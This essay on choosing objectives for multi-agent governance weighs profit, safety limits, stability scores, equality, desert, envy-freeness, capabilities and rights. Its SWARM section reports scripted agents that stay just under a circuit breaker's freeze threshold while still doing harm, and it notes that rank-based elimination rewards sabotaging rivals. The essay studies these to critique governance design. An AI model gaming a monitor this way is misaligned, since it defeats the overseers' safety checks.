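An owner who runs a system for profit gives it the objective *u*(*s*) = revenue(*s*) − cost(*s*). Research on social laws, which are restrictions that a designer places on agents before a system starts, uses a more general version. In *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ågotnes (2012) assigns each possible restricted system a value to the designer and each ban a cost, then looks for the set of bans with the largest difference between value and total cost. In his example, the designer of a small messaging system can impose up to four bans. With no bans, the difference is 110. Imposing all four secures every property the designer wants, which is worth 216, but costs 114, leaving 102. Two other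 sets of bans tie for the best result, 137. The calculation does not include the agents' own goals.

An owner can also pay agents to bring about an outcome. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an interested party who cannot change a game, forbid any action or enforce anything, but can credibly promise payments. The *k* is the amount the party ends up paying, which may be much less than it promises.

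| | Firm 2 drives north | Firm 2 drives south |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 drives north** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 drives south** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The owner of a fuel station on the southern road promises each firm 4 if it drives south while the other drives north. South is now better for each firm whether the other drives north (4 against 3) or south (2 against 0), so both drive south. Since neither drives south alone, the owner pays nothing, and each firm gets 2 instead of 3. Buying cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma costs more. Each agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the buyer has to pay each agent at least 1.

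Anyone defending such an objective has to assume that an owner may use a system for its own benefit as long as it doesn't wrong the agents. That assumption is easy to accept for warehouse robots that all belong to one firm, because maximising throughput then leaves no other principal worse off. Most people think the same way about a shopkeeper who arranges the shelves to sell more. But a promise that cost its maker nothing left both hauliers worse off, even though nobody forced them or lied to them.

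One could reply that the owner should pursue profit only within limits that protect the agents. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, treat the choice of a social law as a procurement auction and look for the most profitable design that is individually rational, meaning that no agent expects to lose by taking part. How much this protects an agent depends on what would happen to it if it didn't take part. If the benchmark is the convoy on the northern road, the condition rules out the fuel station's scheme. If a seller's only alternative to a marketplace is to sell nothing, almost any terms satisfy the condition.

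Governance that maximises welfare can leave an agent worse off than if the designer had left the system alone. In an example from Ågotnes's lectures, one agent gains 4 and the other loses 3 under the law with the highest total utility.

### Safety and forbidden states

Suppose two trains share a single-track tunnel, and *B* is the set of states in which both are inside. If safety is the only concern, the objective can be *u*(*s*) = 0 if *s* is in *B* and *u*(*s*) = 1 otherwise. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) describes earlier work of this kind, in which the designer writes the goal as a logical formula and forbids certain transitions between states, leaving at least one legal way out of each state. These prohibitions succeed if they guarantee that the formula holds.

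Such an objective needs no information about what the agents want. This is an advantage when their utilities are hard to combine, as in the 2007 paper. That paper gives each agent a ranked list of goals, and an agent's utility is the position of the highest goal that the law secures. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that adding these positions across agents would make no sense, because the sixth goal on one list may matter far more than the sixth goal on another.

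Agents may not obey a rule that ignores their goals, though. In the paper's example, two agents share one resource, and a rule requires whoever holds it to pass it on at once. If both comply, each gains 2. If only one complies, it gains nothing and the other gains 3. Each agent therefore has a reason to break the rule, even though the rule benefits both.

Pernpeintner's smart-home governance, which tries to keep the heating off while the window is open, limits the risk of reaching a forbidden state instead of guaranteeing that none occurs. Its cost function is 1 in the forbidden states and 0 elsewhere, so the cost threshold α is an upper bound on the probability that the next state is forbidden. The algorithm removes no more actions than necessary, in the sense that restoring any of them would break the bound. In the simulations, both the cost and the share of actions removed fell over time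 as the governance got better at predicting the agents.

This kind of objective assumes that no gain elsewhere can make up for a forbidden state, and that the permitted states don't differ in any way that should affect governance. The second assumption is implausible in the reservoir example. If the forbidden states are those with a water level below 30%, the governance avoids *s*1 but treats the other three as equally good, even though every farm prefers *s*3 to *s*4. A governance could also prevent collisions in the tunnel by never letting the trains move. Ågotnes's lectures avoid this with a stricter valuation, on which a law has value only if the system can still reach every good state and no bad one. The more common remedy is to treat safety as a constraint and maximise something else within it.

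A constraint still gives safety absolute priority at the threshold. With α at 1%, a law with a 1.01% risk is rejected in favor of one with a 0.99% risk, even if the rejected law is much better for the agents. Defenders can answer that people find a fixed limit easier to check, and harder to argue away under pressure, than a trade-off. That is a good reason when the harm would be grave and the estimates of benefit are poor, as with the trains, but a weak one for the smart home, where exceeding the limit mostly wastes fuel.

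### The SWARM simulations

How much welfare is lost for a given amount of safety is an empirical question. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) study it in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* using SWARM, a simulation framework in which agents propose interactions to one another. SWARM estimates the probability *p* that each interaction is beneficial from signs such as task progress and the amount of rework. Toxicity is the average of 1 − *p* over the interactions that agents accept.

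The strict regime in the main result has a 10% tax, random audits, reputations that fade over time and a circuit breaker that freezes offending agents. Welfare was 40.2% lower under this regime than in a baseline with no governance (108.50 against 181.38), while toxicity was 0.300 in both. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that the regime destroyed value without making the system safer.

The comparison does not support this, because the two societies differ in more than their governance. The baseline has three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceiver. The strict scenario adds another opportunist and an adversary that tries to cause as much harm as possible. It also changes the payoffs so that each bad interaction does more damage. If toxicity stayed the same with worse agents, the governance may have helped.

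The runs that change one rule at a time are more informative.

| Change within the strict scenario | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.300 | 108.50 |
| No tax | 0.294 | 136.15 |
| Circuit breaker at 0.80 instead of 0.35 | 0.327 | 146.99 |
| Circuit breaker at 0.20 instead of 0.35 | 0.335 | 38.21 |

The tax looks like pure waste, but the payoff formulas subtract it from the agents' payoffs without crediting anyone with the revenue. The circuit breaker involves a trade-off. Tightening it from 0.80 to 0.35 lowered toxicity by about 8% and welfare by about 26%, and tightening it beyond that raised toxicity and reduced welfare further.

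Another experiment charged both parties to each dealing for its expected harm. As each party's charge rose from nothing to the full harm, welfare fell from 262 to −68, while toxicity stayed at 0.315. The agents follow scripts and don't react to charges, so the same dealings took place every time and only the accounting changed. The welfare total leaves out the harm when there is no charge, counts it once when each party pays half, and counts it twice when each pays in full. Welfare is 97 when the harm is counted once, so half of the fall comes from including the harm and half from counting it again.

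These results may not generalise far. Each figure comes from five runs with mostly scripted agents, and Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they have not calibrated *p* against human judgements. In a companion simulation that charged the full harm, an adaptive acceptance threshold cut toxicity by 34% and raised welfare by 137%, so losses measured on agents that cannot adapt may be a poor guide to losses among agents that can.

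One of the seven scenarios includes agents scripted to stay just inside the limit at which the circuit breaker would freeze them. It had the highest welfare of the seven, at 354.80, but also a toxicity of 0.353. An objective that only penalises forbidden states gives these agents a perfect score.

### Stability and composite scores

Some designers combine several aims in one number. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, search for rules that maximise a "stability score":

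*S* = max(0, 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict).

Each ingredient ranges from 0 to 1. Six language-model agents in two teams move around a six-by-six grid for 40 turns, gathering materials for their team's building project. They can also talk, steal and attack. Every ten turns an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so at most two of the six survive. The agents all follow a constitution, a short list of rules in plain English. A language model repeatedly rewrites the constitutions based on their scores, and the best ones go on to the next round.

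| Constitution | Projects completed | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude in one attempt | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The first rule of the evolved constitution requires agents to deposit useful materials immediately. Messages and other social acts made up 0.9% of actions under that constitution, compared with 62.2% for agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest, who often announced their plans instead of carrying them out. The game caps survival at a third, and three of the four constitutions, including these two, reach the cap, so the evolved constitution's whole gain over "helpful, harmless and honest" comes from productivity. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective when it wrote its constitution,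 but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the formula for the score. The evolutionary search received the scores in every round, so Claude's constitution may have scored lower partly because Claude had less information.

The formula also determines how much of one moral good can make up for the loss of another. One more survivor out of six adds 0.05 to the score, as much as ten percentage points of project completion. Each act of aggression subtracts 0.02, up to a maximum of ten acts. A killing therefore lowers the score by 0.07, but the score would still rise if the killing somehow increased completion by 15 points. Kumar and colleagues justify the survival term as a Rawlsian concern for the worst-off, but the number of survivors doesn't measure how badly off anyone is. Because scores can't fall below zero, the sabotage constitution and a society with the same conflict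 but no productivity both get 0. Without that floor, they would score about −0.07 and −0.2 respectively.

Anyone who wants governance to maximise this score must accept those rates and believe that the things it measures are what make a society good. Many stable societies have been oppressive, and a tyranny with full warehouses and no open conflict would score well. The best reply is that critics can correct a published formula by adding a term or changing a weight, which they cannot do with a vague commitment to the common good. Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights, and in all of them the evolved constitution beat the helpful one, which beat sabotage. But they only re-scored existing constitutions. Evolution under a heavier penalty for conflict, or with a term for freedom, might have produced different rules.

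### Goods that matter apart from any agent

Someone may think that a full reservoir, a rainforest or a mathematical proof is valuable even if it benefits nobody. A governance can add this value to the agents' utilities: *u*(*s*) = sum of utilities + λ × value of the good. For the reservoir, let that value be the water level in percentage points. The governance then chooses *s*1, the driest state, if λ is below 1/7, and *s*4, the fullest, if λ is above 1/7. It never chooses *s*2 or *s*3, because moving from *s*1 to either of them loses more utility per point of water gained than moving to *s*4. A person who values both the farms and the water and wants a compromise has to change the formula. For example, if water above 60% adds no value, the governance never chooses *s*4, and it chooses *s*3 once λ exceeds 0.2. The choice between states therefore depends as much on how the value of nature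 grows as on the decision to count it.

All the farms prefer *s*3 to *s*4, so choosing *s*4 for the water's sake assumes that a state can be better even though it is worse for everyone. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley supported this assumption with a case in which the last person on Earth, knowing that nobody will come after him, spends his remaining time destroying every living thing he can. In a reservoir version, the last farmer opens the dam for fun, killing the plants that depend on the water. If plants have no welfare, the farmer's utility rises slightly and no one else's changes. Every social welfare function that satisfies the Pareto principle therefore ranks opening the dam above leaving it closed, but most people feel that he does something wrong.

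One can share that feeling without accepting impersonal value. Perhaps the case shows only a callous character, and we dislike callousness because of its effects on other people. Routley's defenders can ask why killing plants for fun is callous if plants don't matter. But habits formed among people and animals might explain the reaction just as well, so the case alone doesn't settle whether there is impersonal value.

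Even if the farmer acts wrongly, it does not follow that a governance should stop him. If a water board exists to serve the agents, and the only agent wants the dam open, the board seems to have no justification for keeping it shut. A defender of the reservoir could appeal to Raz's account of authority, on which stopping the farmer could count as serving him if he has a reason to spare the plants, whether or not he cares about that reason. This will not persuade those who doubt that plants give anyone such a reason.

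Perfectionism is the view that a society should promote human excellence, for example in science or art. Suppose an observatory has ten nights to allocate. One brilliant group would use all ten to make a discovery worth 30 on some scale of scientific achievement, while ten ordinary groups with one night each would produce results worth 2 apiece. A perfectionist would give every night to the brilliant group. Rawls objected that people with different ideals have no agreed standard of excellence, so a government that enforces one imposes some citizens' ideals on the rest. Perfectionists can reply that governments may promote excellence by funding it instead of forbidding the alternatives, and that adding up utilities also relies on a disputed view of what is good. Their position is stronger for an observatory, whose users are all there for astronomy, than for a water board.

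### Equality and levelling down

Some egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Backhouse and colleagues list equality among the non-welfarist values, although a formula that uses only utilities is welfarist in the sense defined earlier. One such formula is *u*(*s*) = sum of utilities − λ × sum of the utility gaps between each pair of agents. The gaps total 22 in *s*1, 10 in *s*2 and 2 in both *s*3 and *s*4. The governance chooses *s*1 if λ is below 1/4, *s*2 if λ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and *s*3 if λ is above 1/2.

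Parfit raised the best-known objection, which he called the levelling-down objection, in his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991). Suppose the governance has chosen *s*1, and a fire then destroys crops on farms A and B until all three farms have a utility of 1. Farm C gains nothing, but the inequality is gone, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the fire made things better in one way. Many people find it hard to see how the fire made things better in any way.

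The philosopher Larry Temkin replies that egalitarians care about other things too, so they can say that the fire was much worse overall and better only in one respect. He also rejects the principle that he thinks gives the objection its force, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He argues that when saints are miserable while unrepentant sinners flourish, this is bad beyond the harm to the saints, even if making the sinners less happy would help nobody. A second example is a policy that uses up resources and also changes who will be born. The people born under it will have poorer lives than the people who would have been born under a different policy, but it is not worse for them, because without it they would not exist.

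Temkin's examples do challenge the principle, but a critic can still deny that equality in particular has impersonal value. Someone can think that sinners deserve less without thinking that a fire at farms A and B would be good in any respect.

The objection has practical consequences only when λ is above 1/2. With three agents, the formula equals (1 − 2λ) times the highest utility, plus the middle one, plus (1 + 2λ) times the lowest. When λ is below 1/2, all three weights are positive, so the governance would never lower one agent's utility unless another gained, and it ranks outcomes as someone would who simply gives more weight to the worse off. When λ is above 1/2, the weight on the best-off agent is negative, and the governance would burn part of farm A's crop even if no one else benefited. Under this formula, it chooses *s*3 exactly when λ is above 1/2, so an egalitarian who wants *s*3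 but no burning needs another argument for *s*3, such as priority for the worst-off.

### Desert

Temkin's saints and sinners illustrate a different objective, that people should get what they deserve. If *d*ᵢ is the utility that agent *i* deserves, the governance can minimise the total distance between each *u*ᵢ(*s*) and *d*ᵢ. Suppose farm A has pumped illegally for years while farm B repaired the shared dam at its own expense. In one state A has 8 and B has 3, and in another A has 3 and B has 8. The sum, the product and the minimum are the same in both, but most people would choose the second. W. D. Ross made a similar comparison in *The Right and the Good* (1930), between a world where the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable and a world with the same amounts of happiness and misery where the vicious are happy and the virtuous miserable. Fred Feldman later proposed keeping the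 utilitarian total but adjusting the value of each benefit according to how much the recipient deserves it.

Distributing by desert assumes that people are responsible for whatever makes them deserving. Rawls doubted this, because even the willingness to make an effort depends on family and circumstances nobody has earned. Nozick answered that people can deserve something because of things they don't deserve. A sculptor, for example, can deserve praise for a statue without having deserved her talent. Nozick's answer seems right about praise but less clearly right about who should have enough water.

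A governance also has to find out who deserves what. It sees agents' actions, but Pernpeintner points out that an action may reflect what an agent expects its competitors to do, a concession to a stronger rival or an attempt to mislead. A farm that pumps heavily might be greedy, or it might fear that its neighbours will empty the reservoir first. Rewarding measured contributions can also do harm. The overseer in Kumar and colleagues' game applies a crude rule of desert by eliminating the lowest contributor. Because only rank counts, an agent can protect itself as effectively by sabotaging a rival as by working harder.

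### Envy-free shares

An allocation is envy-free if no agent would rather have another agent's share than its own. In symbols, *v*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*X*ⱼ) for all agents *i* and *j*, where *X*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share and *v*ᵢ is the value agent *i* places on a share. A governance could aim to minimise the number of pairs in which one agent envies the other. This requires knowing how agents value each other's shares, which can't be determined from their utilities in the actual state.

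Suppose a board can lend out two of its three machines. Farm A values the pump at 5, the tractor at 3 and the harvester at 8. Farm B values the pump at 2 and the other two machines at 5 each. If A gets the pump and B gets the tractor, each farm gets a value of 5 and neither wants to swap. If A gets the pump and B gets the harvester, each still gets 5, but A envies B. A welfarist must treat the two allocations as equally good.

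Envy-freeness is appealing because each agent judges by its own values, so nobody has to compare one farm's gains with another's. It assumes that people have no complaint about fairness if they don't prefer anyone else's share. But it can also be achieved by levelling down. Endriss and colleagues, who discuss ways to measure degrees of envy, require every item to go to some agent. If two farms both want the only harvester, one of them will then be envious whatever the board does. If the board may instead leave the harvester in its shed, doing so removes the envy but helps nobody. Economists usually avoid this by also requiring efficiency. When goods are divisible, agents who start with equal shares and trade in a competitive market can reach an allocation that is both envy-free and efficient.

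A harder objection is that the envy test ignores differences in need. Suppose two farms get equal amounts of water, but one has sandy soil and needs twice as much to grow the same crop. Neither family envies the other's water, but the one with sandy soil goes hungry while the other prospers. The test could cover soil as well as water, as Dworkin did when he counted talents and disabilities among a person's resources. But the board can't redistribute soil, so it would have to estimate how much extra water makes up for poor soil.

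### Capabilities

Amartya Sen proposes looking at what people can do with what they have. He uses "functionings" for the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life, and "capability" for the real freedom to achieve them. A governance might maximise the number of people who can reach a decent level of every important functioning. Under this objective, the family on sandy soil has a claim to more water because it needs more to feed itself. Farm C's owner, who has lost hope of getting any, also has a claim to more, because an owner who is content with a trickle still lacks the freedom to run a working farm.

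Capabilities also differ from what people achieve. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. This matters for governance that works by restriction, since removing an option reduces a person's freedom even if they would never have used it. The smart-home governance partly captures this loss by recording the share of joint actions it has removed. But that measure gives every option equal weight, so closing one of ten equivalent bus routes counts the same as closing the only route to a hospital.

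The capability approach requires someone to decide which capabilities count and how much. Critics mainly object that a philosopher or an official draws up the list, whereas preferences come from the people concerned. Sen leaves the choice to public discussion, while Martha Nussbaum has proposed ten central capabilities, each with a threshold that governments should secure. Neither removes the danger of paternalism, but the approach limits it by securing opportunities that people remain free to refuse. Capabilities are also hard to measure because nobody can directly observe what a person could have done, so governments rely on rough indicators such as the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Backhouse and colleagues count the approach as non-welfarist because it treats a person's welfare as having several dimensions.

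### Stand-ins and rivals

Some of these objectives compete with welfare, and others are ways of pursuing it with the information at hand. A simple test is whether a defender of the objective would object to a change that lowers its score but leaves everyone affected exactly as well off. Someone who wants the trains kept apart because crashes kill people would stop objecting if crashes became harmless, but someone who values the reservoir for its own sake would object to draining it even if no one were worse off. Someone who thinks people should get what they deserve would also object if two people of unequal merit swapped fortunes, even though the total stayed the same.

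Stability is usually a proxy for welfare, since people mostly want order so that they can get on with their lives. Reducing toxicity in SWARM competes with the welfare of the agents who trade, but it is a proxy for the welfare of those whom their dealings harm. An owner's profit is the welfare of one party, and it competes with everyone else's. If having real options is part of a good life, as Sen believes, capabilities are a better measure of welfare than preferences are. If freedom matters in addition to well-being, as he also believes, capabilities compete with welfare.

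Evidence can show that a stand-in for welfare has stopped working, but only a moral argument can count against a rival to welfare. A stand-in and a rival can still have exactly the same formula. A water board may have chosen the reservoir's water level as its objective because full reservoirs used to mean good harvests, or because it thinks the water matters in itself. If the farms switch to crops that need little water, only a board that cared about harvests has a reason to change its objective. A program that has only the formula will keep the reservoir full in either case, so the designer also needs to record why the objective was chosen.

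## Rights, procedures and history

Oesterle's governance utility can be any function from system states to numbers, but this definition is not neutral between moral views. Such a function gives two courses of events the same value whenever they end in the same state. Adopting one therefore assumes that only the state reached matters, which many moral views deny.

### One allocation, two histories

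Suppose farms A, B and C each hold 20 units of water. Farm A could buy 10 units from farm C or steal them. Either way, A ends up with 30 units, B with 20 and C with 10. If the system state records only this allocation, every governance utility has the same value after the sale as after the theft, because it is a function of the state and both histories end in the same state.

Recording bank balances would distinguish the two, since farm C receives money only from the sale, but it would not distinguish the sale from a theft in which farm A leaves the market price in farm C's letterbox. Both farms would then have the same water and money as after a sale, and the only difference would be that farm C had not consented.

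Theft often has bad effects that appear in later states, as when farms buy locks and stop maintaining their sluices. But an undiscovered theft has no such effects, so they can't explain why it is bad. What the board should do next also depends on the past. It should make farm A return the water if A stole it but not if A bought it, so the board can't decide from the allocation alone.

Agents in a stochastic game receive rewards for transitions, so farm C's reward can be lower when the last step was a theft, but not because of a theft that happened a year ago. The governance utility covers only states, so it can't take even the last step into account.

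### Nozick's historical principles

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick calls a principle of justice historical if it makes the justice of a distribution depend on how it came about. His own theory has three parts: a principle for acquiring things nobody owns, a principle for transferring them, and a principle for correcting violations of the other two. If everyone acquired their holdings in these ways, the distribution is just, whatever it looks like. Under an end-state principle, justice depends only on who has what now. Maximising the sum, the product or the minimum of utilities is an end-state principle, and so is maximising any other utility function over states that record no history.

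In his best-known argument, Nozick starts from whatever distribution we think ideal. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. The new distribution no longer fits the ideal, though everyone chose freely. A government that wants to maintain the ideal must either forbid such payments or keep taking money back. A water board faces the same choice if it aims for *s*3 and the farms reach *s*2 by trading.

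Egalitarians can reply that the fans agreed to buy a ticket, not to live in a society where one man is far richer than everyone else, and that their children agreed to neither. Nozick's theory also requires that property was justly acquired in the first place. If farm A owes its water rights to a grandfather who drove other people off the river, later sales cannot make them just, and few communities could trace every right back to a fair beginning. His principle of correction would then require a large redistribution, which is hard to reconcile with his view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, that a legitimate state may only protect rights of life, liberty, property and contract.

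One can accept that history matters without accepting property rights as strong as Nozick's. For example, people who want farm B to prosper because it repaired the dam rely on its past conduct rather than on property title.

### One violation to prevent five

Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than making respect for rights the goal. Suppose raiders will rob five farms unless the water board hands over water that belongs to farm C, and farm C refuses. Suppose also that the state records every theft, so no history is missing. If the objective is *u*(*s*) = −(number of violations), seizing farm C's water scores −1 and refusing scores −5, so the board seizes it. Nozick called an objective of this kind a "utilitarianism of rights". A side constraint would require the board to refuse. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, illustrates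 the difference with a starker case, in which killing one innocent person would stop someone else from killing two.

Nozick's reason for such constraints is again the separateness of persons. An introduction to his work from Essential Scholars (2022) quotes his remark that a person's life "is the only life he has". But the five other farmers also have only one life each. Consequentialists can therefore reply as they did to Foot, that there should be as few such wrongs as possible.

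A defender can answer that farm C has a complaint against the board, while the five have a complaint against the raiders. This answer works well for a private person but less well for a board whose job includes protecting the farms, because the five can also complain that the board failed them. Many legal systems let a government take property in an emergency if it pays compensation, which suggests that people treat some rights as constraints with exceptions. Nozick himself left open whether a constraint still holds when breaking it would prevent a catastrophe.

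Oesterle's framework allows a designer to set constraints outside *u* by listing measures that the governance may never take. The governance then maximises *u* with the remaining measures. The rule of least restriction likewise applies in addition to *u*.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights also conflict with the Pareto principle. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no social choice rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and even a very small sphere of personal liberty. His example, which Econlib retells, concerns *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned for obscenity. The three options are that only Prude reads it (*a*), only Lewd reads it (*b*), or nobody does (*c*).

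Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it, so he ranks the options *c*, *a*, *b*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because it might do him good, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread. He ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*. The conflict takes four steps:

1. Options *a* and *c* differ only in whether Prude reads a book. That is his business, and he prefers not to, so *c* must rank above *a*.
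2. Options *b* and *c* differ only in whether Lewd reads a book. He wants to, so *b* must rank above *c*.
3. Both prefer *a* to *b*, so by the Pareto principle *a* must rank above *b*.
4. Now *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. Whatever society chooses, it goes against either a personal right or a unanimous preference.

Sen's condition of liberty requires only that at least two people each get their way over at least one pair of options. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of slides with the same title as his article, uses an even weaker condition, in which each person needs a say in only one direction, such as being able to secure *x* over *y* but not *y* over *x*.

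The same problem can arise in cases that don't involve novels. Suppose *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* are four different options, and one person can secure *x* over *y* while another can secure *z* over *w*. If the first ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*, both prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, and the result is again a cycle.

A governance utility assigns each state a number, so it can't produce a cycle and has to violate either the Pareto principle or someone's right. To see which, we can add the case in which both people read the book, then assign utilities to the outcomes that fit the two rankings. Prude's utility comes first in each cell.

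| | Lewd leaves the book alone | Lewd reads it |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads it** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Prude leaves it alone** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These utilities are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma. If each chooses for himself, Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer that only Prude read. That outcome also has the highest sum, product and minimum of utilities. Here, banning defection makes Prude read a book he hates and keeps Lewd from reading one he wants to read, though the same ban looked like a clear improvement when the agents were two anonymous players. Governance based only on utilities can't distinguish the two cases.

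### Contracts and permitted actions

Two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, argued that Sen had defined liberalism incorrectly but, as he noted in his reply, they did not question his proof. Most later replies to Sen also concern definitions, specifically what a right is.

Kaplow and Shavell regard the rights in the example as ones that people can waive. If Prude and Lewd both prefer *a* to *b*, they can sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, and forbidding the contract would only make both worse off. This is a good reply when a right protects something people often trade, such as a claim to water. It is less convincing for reading, because somebody would have to check that Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. The reply also doesn't support imposing *a*. People who can waive a right may decide not to, whereas a governance system that maximises the sum would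 impose *a* without asking either of them.

Another reply is that rights should not rank outcomes. Nozick thought that rights restrict the options before any social ranking applies, and later theorists developed this idea using game forms. A game form lists the agents, the actions each may take and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not the agents' preferences. Prude's right is then his permission to read or not to read. No cycle arises, because this right does not require society to rank *c* above *a*. Prude and Lewd each use their permission, and the outcome is *b*.

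This seems closer to how people usually talk about rights. It also matters for a governance that works by restriction, because removing an action changes the game form. If Lewd's right is a permission to read, a governance that bans reading violates it even in a state where Lewd wouldn't have opened the book. But the conflict with the Pareto principle remains, since both people still prefer *a* to *b* and the governance must leave them with *b*. Some rights also concern outcomes. A right not to breathe other people's smoke protects a person from what others do, so it wouldn't appear in a list of that person's own permitted actions.

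Limiting which preferences count might help, for example by ignoring people's wishes about what others read, as Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences suggests. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, Christian List argues that a similar paradox arises for republican freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit understands as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. List also argues that restricting the range of preferences does not easily resolve it. This makes sense, since a person who stays free only because the neighbours happen to want nothing objectionable is still subject to their power.

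### Writing the past into the state

A designer who wants to distinguish a sale from a theft can record in the state which one occurred. The allocation (30, 20, 10) then becomes two states, one marked "sold" and one marked "stolen", and *u* can assign them different values. To account for Diamond's fair lottery, the state must likewise record whether the board tossed a coin.

A complete record of past actions soon becomes impractical. If each of three farms either pumps or doesn't in each round, there are eight joint actions per round and over a billion possible histories after ten rounds. Designers can usually keep a summary, such as how much water each farm has taken without permission. But choosing what to include means deciding which parts of the past matter morally, so whoever defines the states makes an ethical choice before anyone has chosen an objective.

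Philosophers use the same method, which they call consequentialising, to argue that every moral theory can be recast as an instruction to maximise something. They treat whatever matters morally in a theory as part of the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome. If it forbids the board to seize water, the board loses 1,000 points for each seizure it commits, so it refuses to seize farm C's water even to save five other farms.

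The recast theory can still differ from the original. With that penalty, the board would seize water from one farm today to stop itself from seizing it from five tomorrow, which a strict constraint forbids. It would also accept a 0.1% risk of seizing water for any benefit worth more than 1 unit. A larger penalty would make such cases rarer, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh any finite penalty.

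### Brown's limits on consequentialising

Brown shows that some theories resist this treatment altogether. He represents a moral theory as a rule that says which options are permissible for a given agent with a given menu. The options are possible worlds, complete with their histories. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the permissible options are always the highest-ranked ones on the menu. For finite menus, he proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

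- **Agent neutrality.** What is permissible doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas.** Every menu contains at least one permissible option.
- **Dominance.** If *x* is permissible and *y* is wrong on one menu, *y* is wrong on every menu that contains *x*.

Side constraints violate agent neutrality. Suppose an upstream board and a downstream board must each choose between a world in which only the upstream board seizes water and a world in which only the downstream board does. Under a side constraint against seizing water, each should choose the world in which it does not seize water, so no single ranking can guide both. A designer with one board can avoid this problem by penalising only that board's seizures, but with two boards needs a separate objective for each.

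Theories with absolute rights can violate the second condition. If two farms each have an absolute right to the last 10 units of water, every allocation is wrong. A ranking of finitely many options always has at least one top option, so it can't represent a case where every option is wrong. Brown counts this in favour of consequentialism, because he finds moral dilemmas implausible.

Dominance excludes some theories that a governance might well adopt. Suppose a board permits any state whose total utility is at least 75% of the highest available. With all four reservoir states available, the threshold is 15, so *s*2 is permissible and *s*3 is wrong. If *s*1 becomes unavailable, the threshold falls to 12.75, and *s*2 and *s*3 are both permissible. No fixed numbers for *s*2 and *s*3 fit both verdicts.

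A board that refuses to compare the farms and rejects only states that are Pareto-inferior to another available state has the same problem. When all the states are available, it permits *s*1 but rejects *s*4, because every farm prefers *s*3 to *s*4. If only *s*1 and *s*4 are available, it permits both, because farm C prefers *s*4 to *s*1. Chang's right to a fair outcome also violates dominance, since making *r* available changed the choice from *p* to *q*.

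Value could depend on the agent or the available options, so that each board has its own ranking. Brown objects that many such rankings would then fit the theory equally well, because comparisons between one board's outcomes and another's never affect what anyone should do. Brown concludes that there would be no single "good" that everyone should maximise. This is a serious objection to a theory of what goodness is, but a programmer has less reason to worry, since different utility functions often lead to the same behaviour.

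Other philosophers dispute the link between constraints and agent-relative aims. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues, against Brown among others, that consequentialism can be agent-neutral and still include constraints if it assesses states from a first-person perspective. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that theories with constraints can be agent-neutral, and that their defenders need not disagree with consequentialists about which acts are right. For example, an onlooker might think it worse for the board to rob farm C to prevent five robberies than for the five robberies to go ahead. If everyone should rank the two outcomes that way, the ranking gives every agent the same aim.

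Even a successful recasting explains little. Brown takes consequentialism to claim only that right acts and best outcomes coincide, not that acts are right because their outcomes are best, and he lets "the good" mean whatever one ought to maximise. On that definition, the board's 1,000-point penalty is no reason to leave farm C's water alone. The designer chose the penalty because seizing the water would be wrong, so the number can't show someone who doubts this that it is wrong. The recasting is still useful because a learning algorithm needs a number to maximise, but a rights theory and a welfare theory remain different theories even when both can be given to the same algorithm.

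### Tasks that no reward on states can express

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, has a similar limit. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can convey with such a reward. One kind of task is a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The reward should make all of those policies optimal and all others worse. They proved that for some such sets, no Markovian reward does this.

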